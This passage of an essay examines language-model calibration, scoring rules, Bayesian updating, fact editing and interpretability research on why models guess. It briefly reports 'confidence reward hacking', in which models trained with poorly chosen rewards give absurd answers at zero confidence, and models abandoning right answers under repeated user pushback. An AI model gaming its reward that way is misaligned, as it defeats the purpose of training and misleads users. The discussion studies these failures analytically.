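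The theorem covers how often a model produces a statement, but not how much confidence the model attaches to that statement. A model that guessed a stranger's birthday and said the guess had a 1/365 chance of being right would be well calibrated in the ordinary sense and would mislead few people.

### After post-training

Researchers noticed early that post-training harms calibration. Two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and Vempala, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in 2022, along with a simple repair. They divided the model's score for each option by 2.5 before turning the scores into probabilities. With two options, this changes a probability of 99% to about 86% and leaves 50% unchanged. This repair largely fixed calibration on three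 sets of questions without changing which option the model ranked first. Post-training had therefore distorted the model's confidence more than it had destroyed the information behind it.

Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six of them before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These are their results for three of the models, with the post-trained versions answering in the usual chat format:

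| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

After post-training, all six models were more accurate but worse calibrated, and their Brier scores were worse. A developer would therefore prefer the post-trained version of every model if judging only by accuracy, but the original if judging only by Brier score.

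Part of the problem is that post-trained models give higher confidence ratings to answers labelled as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models identical answers, labelled either as the model's own or as the user's. When the models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", their ratings averaged 27 percentage points higher for answers labelled as their own. Who gave an answer could be relevant if one party were more reliable, but these answers were identical, so the label was no evidence about whether they were right.

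*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of how six frontier models misjudge authors' ages, found that for five of the models, stated confidence either carried no information about whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the confidence figure revealed more about which model had answered than about whether the answer was right. This is a failure of discrimination, so lowering every figure by the same amount would not fix it. The study covers only one unusual task, though, and the models may do better on ordinary questions.

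*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that nothing stops calibration from getting worse, because developers train models for accuracy and rarely check calibration. This is plausible, and it suggests that developers could improve calibration by rewarding it.

### Paying for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained two copies on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also stated its confidence in each answer, and they subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward.

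On questions of this kind, the first copy was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. The second was right 62.1% of the time and had an error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 for the first copy and 0.21 for the second. The reward therefore improved calibration on these other sets too, but much less than on the training questions.

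The second copy also had a better Brier score on the first kind of question, 0.21 against 0.37. Most of this gain came from lower overall confidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score about 0.235, so the second copy's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones accounts for only the drop from 0.235 to 0.21.

A calibration reward can also encourage bad answers, because a model that gives a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues proved that their reward does not encourage this. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) and the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the penalty were doubled, a model whose best answer had a 30%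 chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 for giving that answer and 0 for giving an absurd one. With the logarithmic score as the penalty, the expected reward for the best answer would be about −0.31.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They report that models trained with the wrong rewards do it on some questions in practice. They also worked out exactly which rewards prevent it. There are infinitely many such rewards, so a developer who wants both accuracy and calibration still has to choose one.

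### Two scores, two winners

Proper scoring rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose ten claims are all true. Forecaster F gives each a probability of 0.65, and forecaster G gives nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.001.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| G | 0.0999 | 0.700 |

Lower is better on both rules, so G does better by the Brier score and F by the logarithmic score. Both rules encourage honest reporting, and neither the claims nor the credences are in dispute.

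A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), explains the disagreement by connecting proper scoring rules with simple decisions between two options. Levinstein illustrates the connection with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She loses 1 if she takes it and it rains, 2 if she takes it and it stays dry, 4 if she leaves it and it rains, and nothing if she leaves it and it stays dry. With a credence of *x* in rain, she expects to lose 2 − *x* with the umbrella and 4*x* without it, so she should take it if *x* is above 2/5. For this decision, a credence of 0.41 is as good as a credence of 0.99, because both lead her to take the umbrella.

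The threshold for acting varies between decisions. At a threshold of *q*, we can scale the losses so that the loss is 1 − *q* for failing to act on a true claim and *q* for acting on a false one. Someone who does not know which decisions she will face can average these losses over all thresholds, giving more weight to those she expects to meet often or with more at stake. Schervish's theorem implies that any such average is a proper scoring rule, and that practically every proper scoring rule is such an average.

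The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. Someone with a credence of *x* in a true claim fails to act at every threshold from *x* up to 1, so her score is

∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − *q*) d*q* = (1 − *x*)².

The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes, grows without limit near 0 and 1. With that weight, her score is

∫ₓ¹ (1/*q*) d*q* = −ln *x*.

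When a claim is true, failing to act at a threshold of 1% counts about twice as much as failing at 50% by the Brier score, and 50 times as much by the logarithmic score. G's credence of 0.001 leads to a failure at nearly every threshold, including the very low ones, which is why the logarithmic score punishes it so heavily. If we count the true claims on which each forecaster would fail to act, it is clear that neither is better in general:

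| Threshold for acting | F's failures | G's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 to 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 to 0.99 | 10 | 1 |
| Above 0.99 | 10 | 10 |

If the claims are about gas leaks and the action is opening a window, the threshold is low and F is better. If the claims are birth years and the action is printing one in an encyclopedia unchecked, the threshold is high and G is better.

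Levinstein concludes that the right scoring rule depends on the decisions someone expects to face, so the same person may need several. The difference between a credence of 0.01 and one of 0.0001 that her house will burn down matters because it affects how much she should pay for insurance. But most of her decisions about rain depend on whether her credence is above or below about a half. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to machine learning, with a version of the Brier score that counts only a chosen range of thresholds. They also looked at papers from three major conferences and found that most researchers either evaluated a system at one fixed threshold or counted only its top-ranked cases.

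Some philosophers think accuracy is valuable apart from any decision, and that one rule, usually the Brier score, measures it correctly for everyone. Levinstein does not claim to refute them, but they have to explain why a credence of 0.001 in a true claim should count as an error of about 1 rather than 6.9, as it does under the logarithmic score. It is hard to see what fact about truth could settle this. Stich held that someone has to choose the goal of an assessment. Even people who have all chosen accuracy still have to choose what kind of accuracy they want.

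### What a wrong answer costs

A model that answers questions also has to decide when to say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a credence of *c* in its best answer expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from giving it. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this into *c*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *c*)*t*, which is simply *c* − *t*. So answering is worthwhile only if *c* is greater than *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests use this penalty and tell the model what *t* is. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 (they print 2, apparently a slip), and 0.9 means 9.

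Most tests set the penalty for wrong answers at zero, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science and software repair, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Some exams for people do penalise wrong answers, such as India's engineering entrance exam and, in the past, the American SAT.

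The size of the penalty can decide which of two models is better. Suppose that on 100 questions a bold model gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while a careful model gets 55 right and 5 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 40:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Bold model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.375 | 0.6 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 10 |

The test results show that the models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.6, but not what the penalty should be. In a pub quiz there is no penalty, so the bold model is better. In a family history that cousins will copy for decades, one wrong birth year may do more harm than several gaps.

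Kalai and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that the test announce its threshold, *t*. A model could then answer more often when *t* is low and less often when it is high, rather than keep a fixed level of caution, and a single model might be the best at every threshold. They think the penalty would ideally reflect real harms, but that these vary too much between users for a test to capture, so the announced threshold could even be random. Announcing it would take the choice of threshold out of the model's design, but users would still have to name one or accept the developer's default.

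Tan and colleagues show that this choice and the choice of a scoring rule are closely related. Imagine that a model states its confidence *c* once and then sits exams at every threshold, answering only those with *t* below *c*. If we give the exam at threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*), its total for a right answer is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *c*)²,

and its total for a wrong answer is

−∫₀ᶜ 2*t* d*t* = −*c*².

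These are the rewards that Damani and colleagues used. Other weights give other rewards, and honesty and effort still maximize the expected reward as long as no threshold has a weight of zero. Some rewards punish slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the opposite. This would make no difference to a model that always estimated its chance of being right correctly. But real networks misjudge that chance, and Tan and colleagues found that models trained with different rewards tended to err in the direction their reward punished less. A developer who uses the Brier score because it is familiar is also choosing a set of weights.

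### Forecasts that are worse for every purpose

Some comparisons don't depend on such choices. Suppose a third model answers the same 60 questions as the careful one but gets 50 right and 10 wrong. It does worse whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, so we can reject it without choosing one.

The same holds for some forecasters. The first of the three who judged 100 claims gave each of them 0.3, and the second gave 0.9 to 30 and 3/70 to the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, someone who relied on the first would act on none of the claims and miss all 30 true ones, for a loss of 30 × 0.5 = 15. Someone who relied on the second would act on 3 false claims and miss 3 true ones, for a loss of 6 × 0.5 = 3. The second forecaster does better at every threshold between 3/70 and 0.9, and outside that range the two lead to the same actions. By Schervish's theorem, he therefore does at least as well on every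 proper scoring rule. This is the same as Loewer's result about Harry's flight, because the second forecaster knows how to divide the claims and can ignore the division when it does not help.

Miscalibration can also be worse for some purposes and better for none. Suppose that a model gives 0.9 to a large group of claims, of which 60% are true. If it gave them 0.6 instead, a user would act differently only if her threshold for acting were between 0.6 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, for example, acting on a false claim loses her 0.8 and failing to act on a true one loses her 0.2. If she trusts the figure of 0.9, she acts on every claim, and her average loss is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If she is given 0.6, she acts on none, and her average loss is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The lower figure is better throughout this range and makes no difference outside it. So there is a reason to say that the model should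 have been 60% sure about the chemist, whichever decision the user faces. We can criticise the figure of 0.9 without first agreeing on a purpose, as we can with incoherent credences, which Joyce showed to be less accurate than some alternative however things turn out.

However, F and G are each better at some thresholds, just as the bold and careful models are each better at some penalties. In such cases someone has to say which decisions matter. The argument against the figure of 0.9 also covers only people who act on that figure and suffer the consequences of their mistakes. It leaves out the company that profits from unchecked answers.

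## Whether Bayesian updating in models shows how they ought to update

Calibration concerns credences at a single time, but a thinker also has to change its credences when it learns something new. The usual standard for this is Bayes' rule. Researchers have found that trained networks come close to the rule in some tasks and depart from it in others. These comparisons can't establish whether a network ought to follow the rule, so we can't conclude from them that a network reasons well when it follows the rule and badly when it doesn't.

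### One toss of a coin

Suppose a box holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A woman picks one at random, so her credence that she has the first coin is 0.5, and then tosses it once. Bayes's rule gives her new credence in a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*).

P(*h*) is her credence beforehand, called the prior, and P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Her overall probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Her credence that it is the first coin becomes 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 if the coin lands heads, and 0.2 if it lands tails.

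Before the toss she thinks heads and tails equally likely, so she expects her later credence to be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 on average. This equals her present credence, as the martingale property requires. If she expected to end up at 0.6 on average, she would already have a reason to move to 0.6. The property is a useful test, but a thinker can pass it without following Bayes's rule. Someone who moved only to 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails would also average 0.5.

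Philosophers defend Bayes's rule with arguments much like those for probabilistic credences, which appeal to accuracy or to sure losses at betting.

### Learning from the prompt

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, and then another English word, the model will usually supply the French for it. In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. As *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) explains it, the training text comes from a mixture of hidden sources, or "concepts", and a model that reads a prompt in effect infers which source probably produced it.

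For example, suppose casual writers end sentences about bats with "blind" 90% of the time and zoologists do so 10% of the time, with the rest ending in "sighted". If a prompt opens with a sentence ending in "sighted", Bayes's rule raises the probability that the writer is a zoologist from 25% to 75% and lowers the probability that the next sentence about bats ends in "blind" from 70% to 30%.

Pretraining favours Bayesian inference. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a Bayesian predictor adapts to a new task from fewer examples, on average, than any other predictor, as long as the task belongs to the range it was built for. A network trained on text from many sources should therefore predict better the closer it comes to Bayesian inference.

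*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a search for the probabilities themselves inside a small network trained on sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. After each symbol, an ideal observer who knew the process could work out how probable each hidden state was. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal pattern. A simple projection of the network's activations closely resembled that pattern. This is good evidence that the network carried the information that Bayesian updating requires. But the experimenters knew the hidden states because they had chosen the process, and nobody has a list of the hidden states for ordinary text.

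The evidence from full-sized language models is less favourable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a version of the martingale property on models released between 2020 and 2023, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. In their example, a drug company has results for the first 50 of 100 trial patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model should make the same prediction for patient 51 as for patient 100. Its prediction should also stay the same, on average, if it first invents results for other patients, because invented results provide no evidence about the drug.

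In the simplest test, Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 simulated coin tosses and had it continue the sequence. When the models continued for 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. More models fell outside the range when they continued for 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about symptoms and diseases.

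These models are now old, and the newer ones did not do better. On the coins, GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian standard than GPT-4, perhaps because GPT-4 had been post-trained. Falck and colleagues also had to decide which failures to count. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has about a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 tosses, so almost any model would fail a long enough test. They therefore kept the sequences short, removed outliers and ignored some statistical properties that rarely matter in practice. These choices seem sensible, but they depend on a view about which departures from Bayes's rule are bad.

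### Changing an answer under advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when someone disagrees with them. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then told it what another language model had answered and how often that model was right. This other model did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy. They showed Gemma its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

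If a thinker has credence *c* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the only alternative, Bayes's rule gives the original answer a new credence of

*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

This is below one half exactly when *c* is less than *a*, so a Bayesian switches only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched much more readily:

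| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row the adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement is no evidence at all.

Averaged over all the accuracies, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount, and supporting advice by 1.095 times. This breaks the martingale property. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer and consults an adviser who is right 70% of the time. A Bayesian would fall to 50% if they disagreed and rise to about 84% if they agreed. It would expect agreement with probability 0.58, so its average later credence would still be 70%, as the martingale property requires. With Gemma's ratios, the model would fall to about 18% or rise to about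 86%, for an average of about 58%, which is 12 percentage points lower than before it asked for advice.

When Gemma could see its first answer, it made the opposite mistake. Its confidence in that answer rose by about 21 points even when the adviser's answer was hidden. The models in the calibration studies similarly rated an answer more highly when it was labelled as their own. Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer only 39% of the time, compared with 85% when its first answer was hidden. GPT-4o showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers had no access to its confidence.

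Users rarely state how accurate they are, which makes it harder to say when a model should defer to them. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that a chemist was born in 1871, and the user replies, "No, he wasn't." If users dispute 5% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the model's credence should fall to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10), or about 0.29, and it should defer. If users dispute 20% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, its credence should fall only to about 0.73. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2023 in which people talked chatbots into some false claims but not others. To decide whether those chatbots were too compliant, we would need to know how often people who make such claims are right.

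Some cases of a model yielding to a user are easier to criticise. A user who repeats "Are you sure?" three times gives hardly more evidence than a user who asks once. If a model keeps its answer twice and changes it the third time, it is probably responding to something other than evidence. Training for approval could produce this behaviour if raters like models that agree with them.

### Why following the rule is not enough

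In one sense, every model that predicts text token by token is Bayesian. We can multiply its successive probabilities to get a probability for any whole text, and its prediction for each new token follows from these probabilities by Bayes's rule. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and 0.6 on the second, whatever happened on the first. Its probability for two heads is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability of heads on the first toss gives 0.6 for heads on the second, as the rule requires.

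This model would fail Falck and colleagues' test, because its forecast for the second toss differs from its forecast for the first. But someone who thought the coin was becoming more biased towards heads would make the same forecasts and could follow Bayes's rule perfectly. Failing the test shows that a model does not treat the tosses as interchangeable. Falck and colleagues restrict their claim to data whose order doesn't matter, and for such data it is fair to criticise a model that fails. But we criticise this model because we know that coins don't work as its forecasts imply, not because it has broken Bayes's rule.

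A network can also update well about the wrong thing. For example, it can infer from the opening of a text who is probably writing without learning anything about bats. Finding that a network's in-context learning is Bayesian would therefore show, at most, that it updates as a predictor of text should.

Psychologists had a similar debate about people. One of them, John Anderson, developed a method called rational analysis. As *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* describes it, a researcher identifies the goal of a mental process, makes assumptions about the environment and the mind's limits, and works out the best way to reach the goal. For example, recognising Rover as a Labrador helps someone predict that he will be friendly, and Anderson argued that the best way to sort animals for this purpose is a form of Bayesian updating. If human thinking is close to optimal, the result can then describe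 how people think.

Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, defends this use of norms against critics who doubt that they help us understand the mind. But the method starts with a standard for reaching a goal and uses it to predict behaviour, so it can't also show that the standard is right. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who apply rational analysis to reasoning, come closer to arguing from how people reason to how they should. They hold that people reason in roughly Bayesian ways, that this helps them succeed, and that such success helps to show which standard is appropriate. Their argument also needs the premise that reasoning is good when it brings that kind of success.

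Rational analysis arguably suits trained networks better than people, because we don't have to guess what evolution optimised for. Developers wrote the training objective and can measure how close a network comes to the best possible score. But they chose that objective, and the optimal behaviour is optimal only for it.

Even the evidence that people are Bayesian may not show that they are rational. The philosophers Eberhardt and Danks point out that a rational Bayesian picks the option with the highest expected value. In many experiments, people instead spread their answers in proportion to the probabilities. A Bayesian who wants to be right and has a credence of 0.8 in one of two answers always gives that answer, and is right 80% of the time. A group that gives it 80% of the time is right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Sampling a language model's tokens according to their probabilities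 has the same effect, so a network with ideal credences can still give poor answers.

### Thinkers with limited resources

Exact Bayesian updating is often too much work. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) argues that this undermines the view that Bayesian models show people to be epistemically rational. He accepts Bayes's rule as the standard of rational belief, but notes that in most current models of the mind, people approximate it, sometimes crudely.

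His main example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In one successful model, they run a rough mental simulation of the physics only a few times and go by the results. Experiments have found that people sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy about such scenes. They may think, for instance, that the tower is more likely to fall with the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. Defenders of the model suggest that people sometimes simulate only part of the scene. That may explain why people make this mistake, but as Levy says, they are still wrong.

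One reply is that people are approximately Bayesian, and that this is good enough. Levy answers that a procedure counts as an approximation only if someone uses it as an easier substitute for the right answer, or if it comes close to that answer under known conditions. A handful of mental simulations meets neither condition, unlike a physicist's simulation, which may run thousands of times. Suppose a tower has a 70% chance of falling, and each mental simulation shows it falling with that probability. About one in six people who run five simulations will see it stay up in most of them.

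Levy's answer is convincing about the bricks but less so about networks. The small network with the fractal pattern came close to the right probabilities, under conditions the experimenters could state. Levy is also strict in saying that Bayesian epistemologists require exact conformity. In Joyce's argument, accuracy comes in degrees, so a network that falls short of the ideal can still be more or less accurate.

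Another reply uses a different standard. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths call a thinker "resource-rational" if it makes the best use of limited time and computing power. Suppose someone judges the same tower by running a few simulations and going with the majority. Her judgment of whether it will fall is right 58% of the time with one simulation, about 61% with three and about 63% with five. If a right judgment is worth 1 point and each simulation subtracts 0.01, five simulations are best. If each subtracts 0.02, one is best. A psychologist could measure how long her simulations take, but not how much a right judgment ought to be worth to her.

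Levy objects that resource rationality is about the best means to a goal, so its defenders have changed the question from what we should believe to how we should use our effort. He thinks we still need the stricter standard, both for work such as science and to see how far other standards fall below it. This seems right, because we can't judge whether a shortcut is worthwhile without knowing how much accuracy it loses. But we can use the stricter standard to measure error without being obliged to meet it. If "ought" implies "can", no one is at fault for not doing a calculation that would take longer than a lifetime. This excuse is weaker for a network, because its developer can often pay for more computation.

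### Rival standards

Psychologists have also disagreed about which standard applies to a given task. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards marked A, G, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." By ordinary logic the answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and no 3 would break the rule. Only about 10% of people choose those cards, and many choose A and 3.

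Oaksford and Chater argued that the popular choices are rational if people want the most informative cards for finding out whether the number depends on the letter. Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that logic was the right standard, because people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the logical answer. Both sides accepted the same data, but Oaksford and Chater took their standard from what most people do, while Stanovich and West took theirs from what the most able people do. The data can't show whose choices should count. Stanovich and West later gave up this way of choosing a standard.

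The psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argue that research on thinking should aim at descriptive theories, and they challenge the belief that people ought to conform to a normative standard. Nickerson (2011) replies to them in *Norms, goals, and the study of thinking*. In *From Is to Ought*, Elqayam and Over compare psychologists with linguists, who worry much less about broken rules. A linguist who hears "I don't know nothing" can work out the grammar of the speaker's dialect without correcting the speaker. This approach suits someone who wants to understand a mind, but a developer who has to decide how the next version of a model should respond to advice also needs a normative standard.

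People who agree on Bayes's rule may still disagree about how much weight to give each piece of evidence. As a more lenient comparison, Falck and colleagues include a variant called a fractional posterior, in which each observation counts for less than a full one. Someone who gives the coin toss half weight replaces 0.8 and 0.2 with their square roots, so her credence after heads is 0.894 / (0.894 + 0.447), or about 2/3.

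Giving half weight to a fair report of a toss would be a mistake, but it might be right for documents that copy one another, like the nine in ten that repeated an old error about a chemist's birth year. We couldn't find the right weight from even a complete account of how a network weighs the documents, because we have to investigate how they came to be written.

### Editing a fact

Developers face these questions when they edit a model, changing its weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers have mostly tested edits by checking whether the new answer appears and whether related answers change to fit. Hase and colleagues point out that the second check requires first deciding which related answers ought to change. They list twelve difficulties with editing, several of which concern what a rational thinker would do.

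If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. An edit that makes a model place Seattle's Space Needle in London gives no source for the claim, though a sensible thinker would believe some sources and not others. Hase and colleagues add that a thinker shouldn't spend all its time making its beliefs consistent, and that comparisons of editing methods rarely consider how much computing each method uses.

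Even a small correction leaves open what else a model should revise. If an editor changes a chemist's birth year from 1871 to 1868, the model could conclude that he was three years older when he died, that he died three years earlier, or that his obituary is unreliable. Which conclusion is best depends on what else the model has reason to believe.

Hase and colleagues dealt with this by building an artificial world. They took items such as people and places from the open database Wikidata and added dependencies, such as a link between where people studied and what they do for a living. They trained a small network, with 83 million weights, on sentences about this world, then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and used its answers as the standard. In one test, they edited the network to change the university it gave for the writer Grace Stone Coates. By the Bayesian standard, her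 most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

The network learned the edited facts almost perfectly, but when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time. Hase and colleagues note that a larger network might do better.

The Bayesian standard needed assumptions that Bayes's rule doesn't supply, including how much evidence an edit represents. Suppose a woman could have studied at any of ten universities. The Bayesian model starts by counting one imaginary observation for each, and nine sentences then say that she studied at the first. If an edit in favour of the second counts as *n* further observations, the credence in the second should be (1 + *n*) / (19 + *n*). This is 10% when *n* is 1, 95% when it is 341 and about 98% when it is 1,000. Hase and colleagues used two settings, 1,000 observations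 and the smallest number that would bring the credence to at least 95%.

Hase and colleagues also had to decide which facts in their artificial world depend on which others. In that world, a person's university determines how likely each occupation is, so the Bayesian model predicts Coates's occupation from her university alone. In the real world, someone who had read ten biographies that called her a producer would not conclude that she was a politician after a correction about her education. A network that kept its old answer after the correction would therefore be wrong by the standard of the artificial world but right by ours. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which Bayesian model a network should imitate involves many choices.

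Their test is still useful because they stated these choices, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and rescore the same edits.

### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Researchers can also choose a Bayesian model first and train a network to match it. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested language models on recommending flights, a task in which an assistant has to infer a user's preferences from the flights the user chooses over several rounds. The models did far worse than a "Bayesian Assistant", which updates its estimate of the user's preferences by Bayes's rule. The researchers then trained models to mimic the Bayesian Assistant's predictions, which greatly improved their performance.

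This result makes it harder to excuse a model's poor updating as an unavoidable limit. If ordinary training leaves a network far from the Bayesian standard, training on the right examples can bring it much closer. Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) had reported a similar improvement in small networks trained on artificial texts. The networks' credences were inconsistent at first, but became more coherent after further training on texts the networks had generated themselves.

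The result does not show that the Bayesian Assistant was the right teacher. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) calls Bayesian inference the optimal way to update, which is true if the assumptions built into the teacher fit the users. Suppose a teacher starts by treating a user as equally likely to care most about price or about speed, and assumes that users who care most about price pick the cheaper flight 80% of the time and those who care most about speed pick it 20% of the time. After the user picks the cheaper flight once, the teacher's credence that the user cares most about price is 0.8, as with the coins. Another teacher allows that an employer may have paid for the flight and gives the choice half weight, so its credence is only 2/3.

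A network could learn to imitate either teacher, but imitating one well would not show that this teacher was the better one to copy. To choose between them, researchers would have to find out how people book flights. They would also have to decide what the predictions are for, since an accurate estimate of what a traveller will pay can help an assistant find her a cheap flight or sell her an expensive one.

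## What knowledge of the mechanism adds to a test of the answers

A genealogist can find out how often a model gives the right birth year without knowing how the model works, by asking about a few hundred chemists whose dates she already has and counting the right answers. Goldberg assessed his diagnostic rule in much the same way. If reliability is what makes a way of forming beliefs good, it is unclear what she would gain by looking inside the model. The best-studied case for this question is how models come to answer questions when they don't know the answer.

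### Familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining favours a guess because text that begins this way usually names a sport. The researchers wanted to know what prevents the guess in a chat.

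The researchers built a second, more readable network that imitates much of Haiku's computation. It has 30 million units called features, each of which is active for a limited range of texts and often corresponds to a concept, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another on the way to an answer, then tested the resulting diagram by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

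In the chat about Batkin, some features pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. The can't-answer features seemed to be active by default, because features that respond to any chat activated them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for his name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the can't-answer features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

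The same diagram suggested an explanation for some false answers. Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name one. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Haiku therefore seems to have answered the question about Karpathy because his name was familiar, even though it lacked the fact it needed.

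The researchers changed the features in several of these cases:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate known-answer features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | Haiku sometimes gives a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Haiku does not decline to answer |
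| A paper by Batson | Activate known-answer features | Haiku makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress known-answer features | Haiku eventually declines to answer |

Most of these results fit the diagram, but the third does not. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

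### Whether the model uses the features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They asked it about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly for known names of all four kinds, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another mainly for unknown ones, such as the invented "20 Angry Men".

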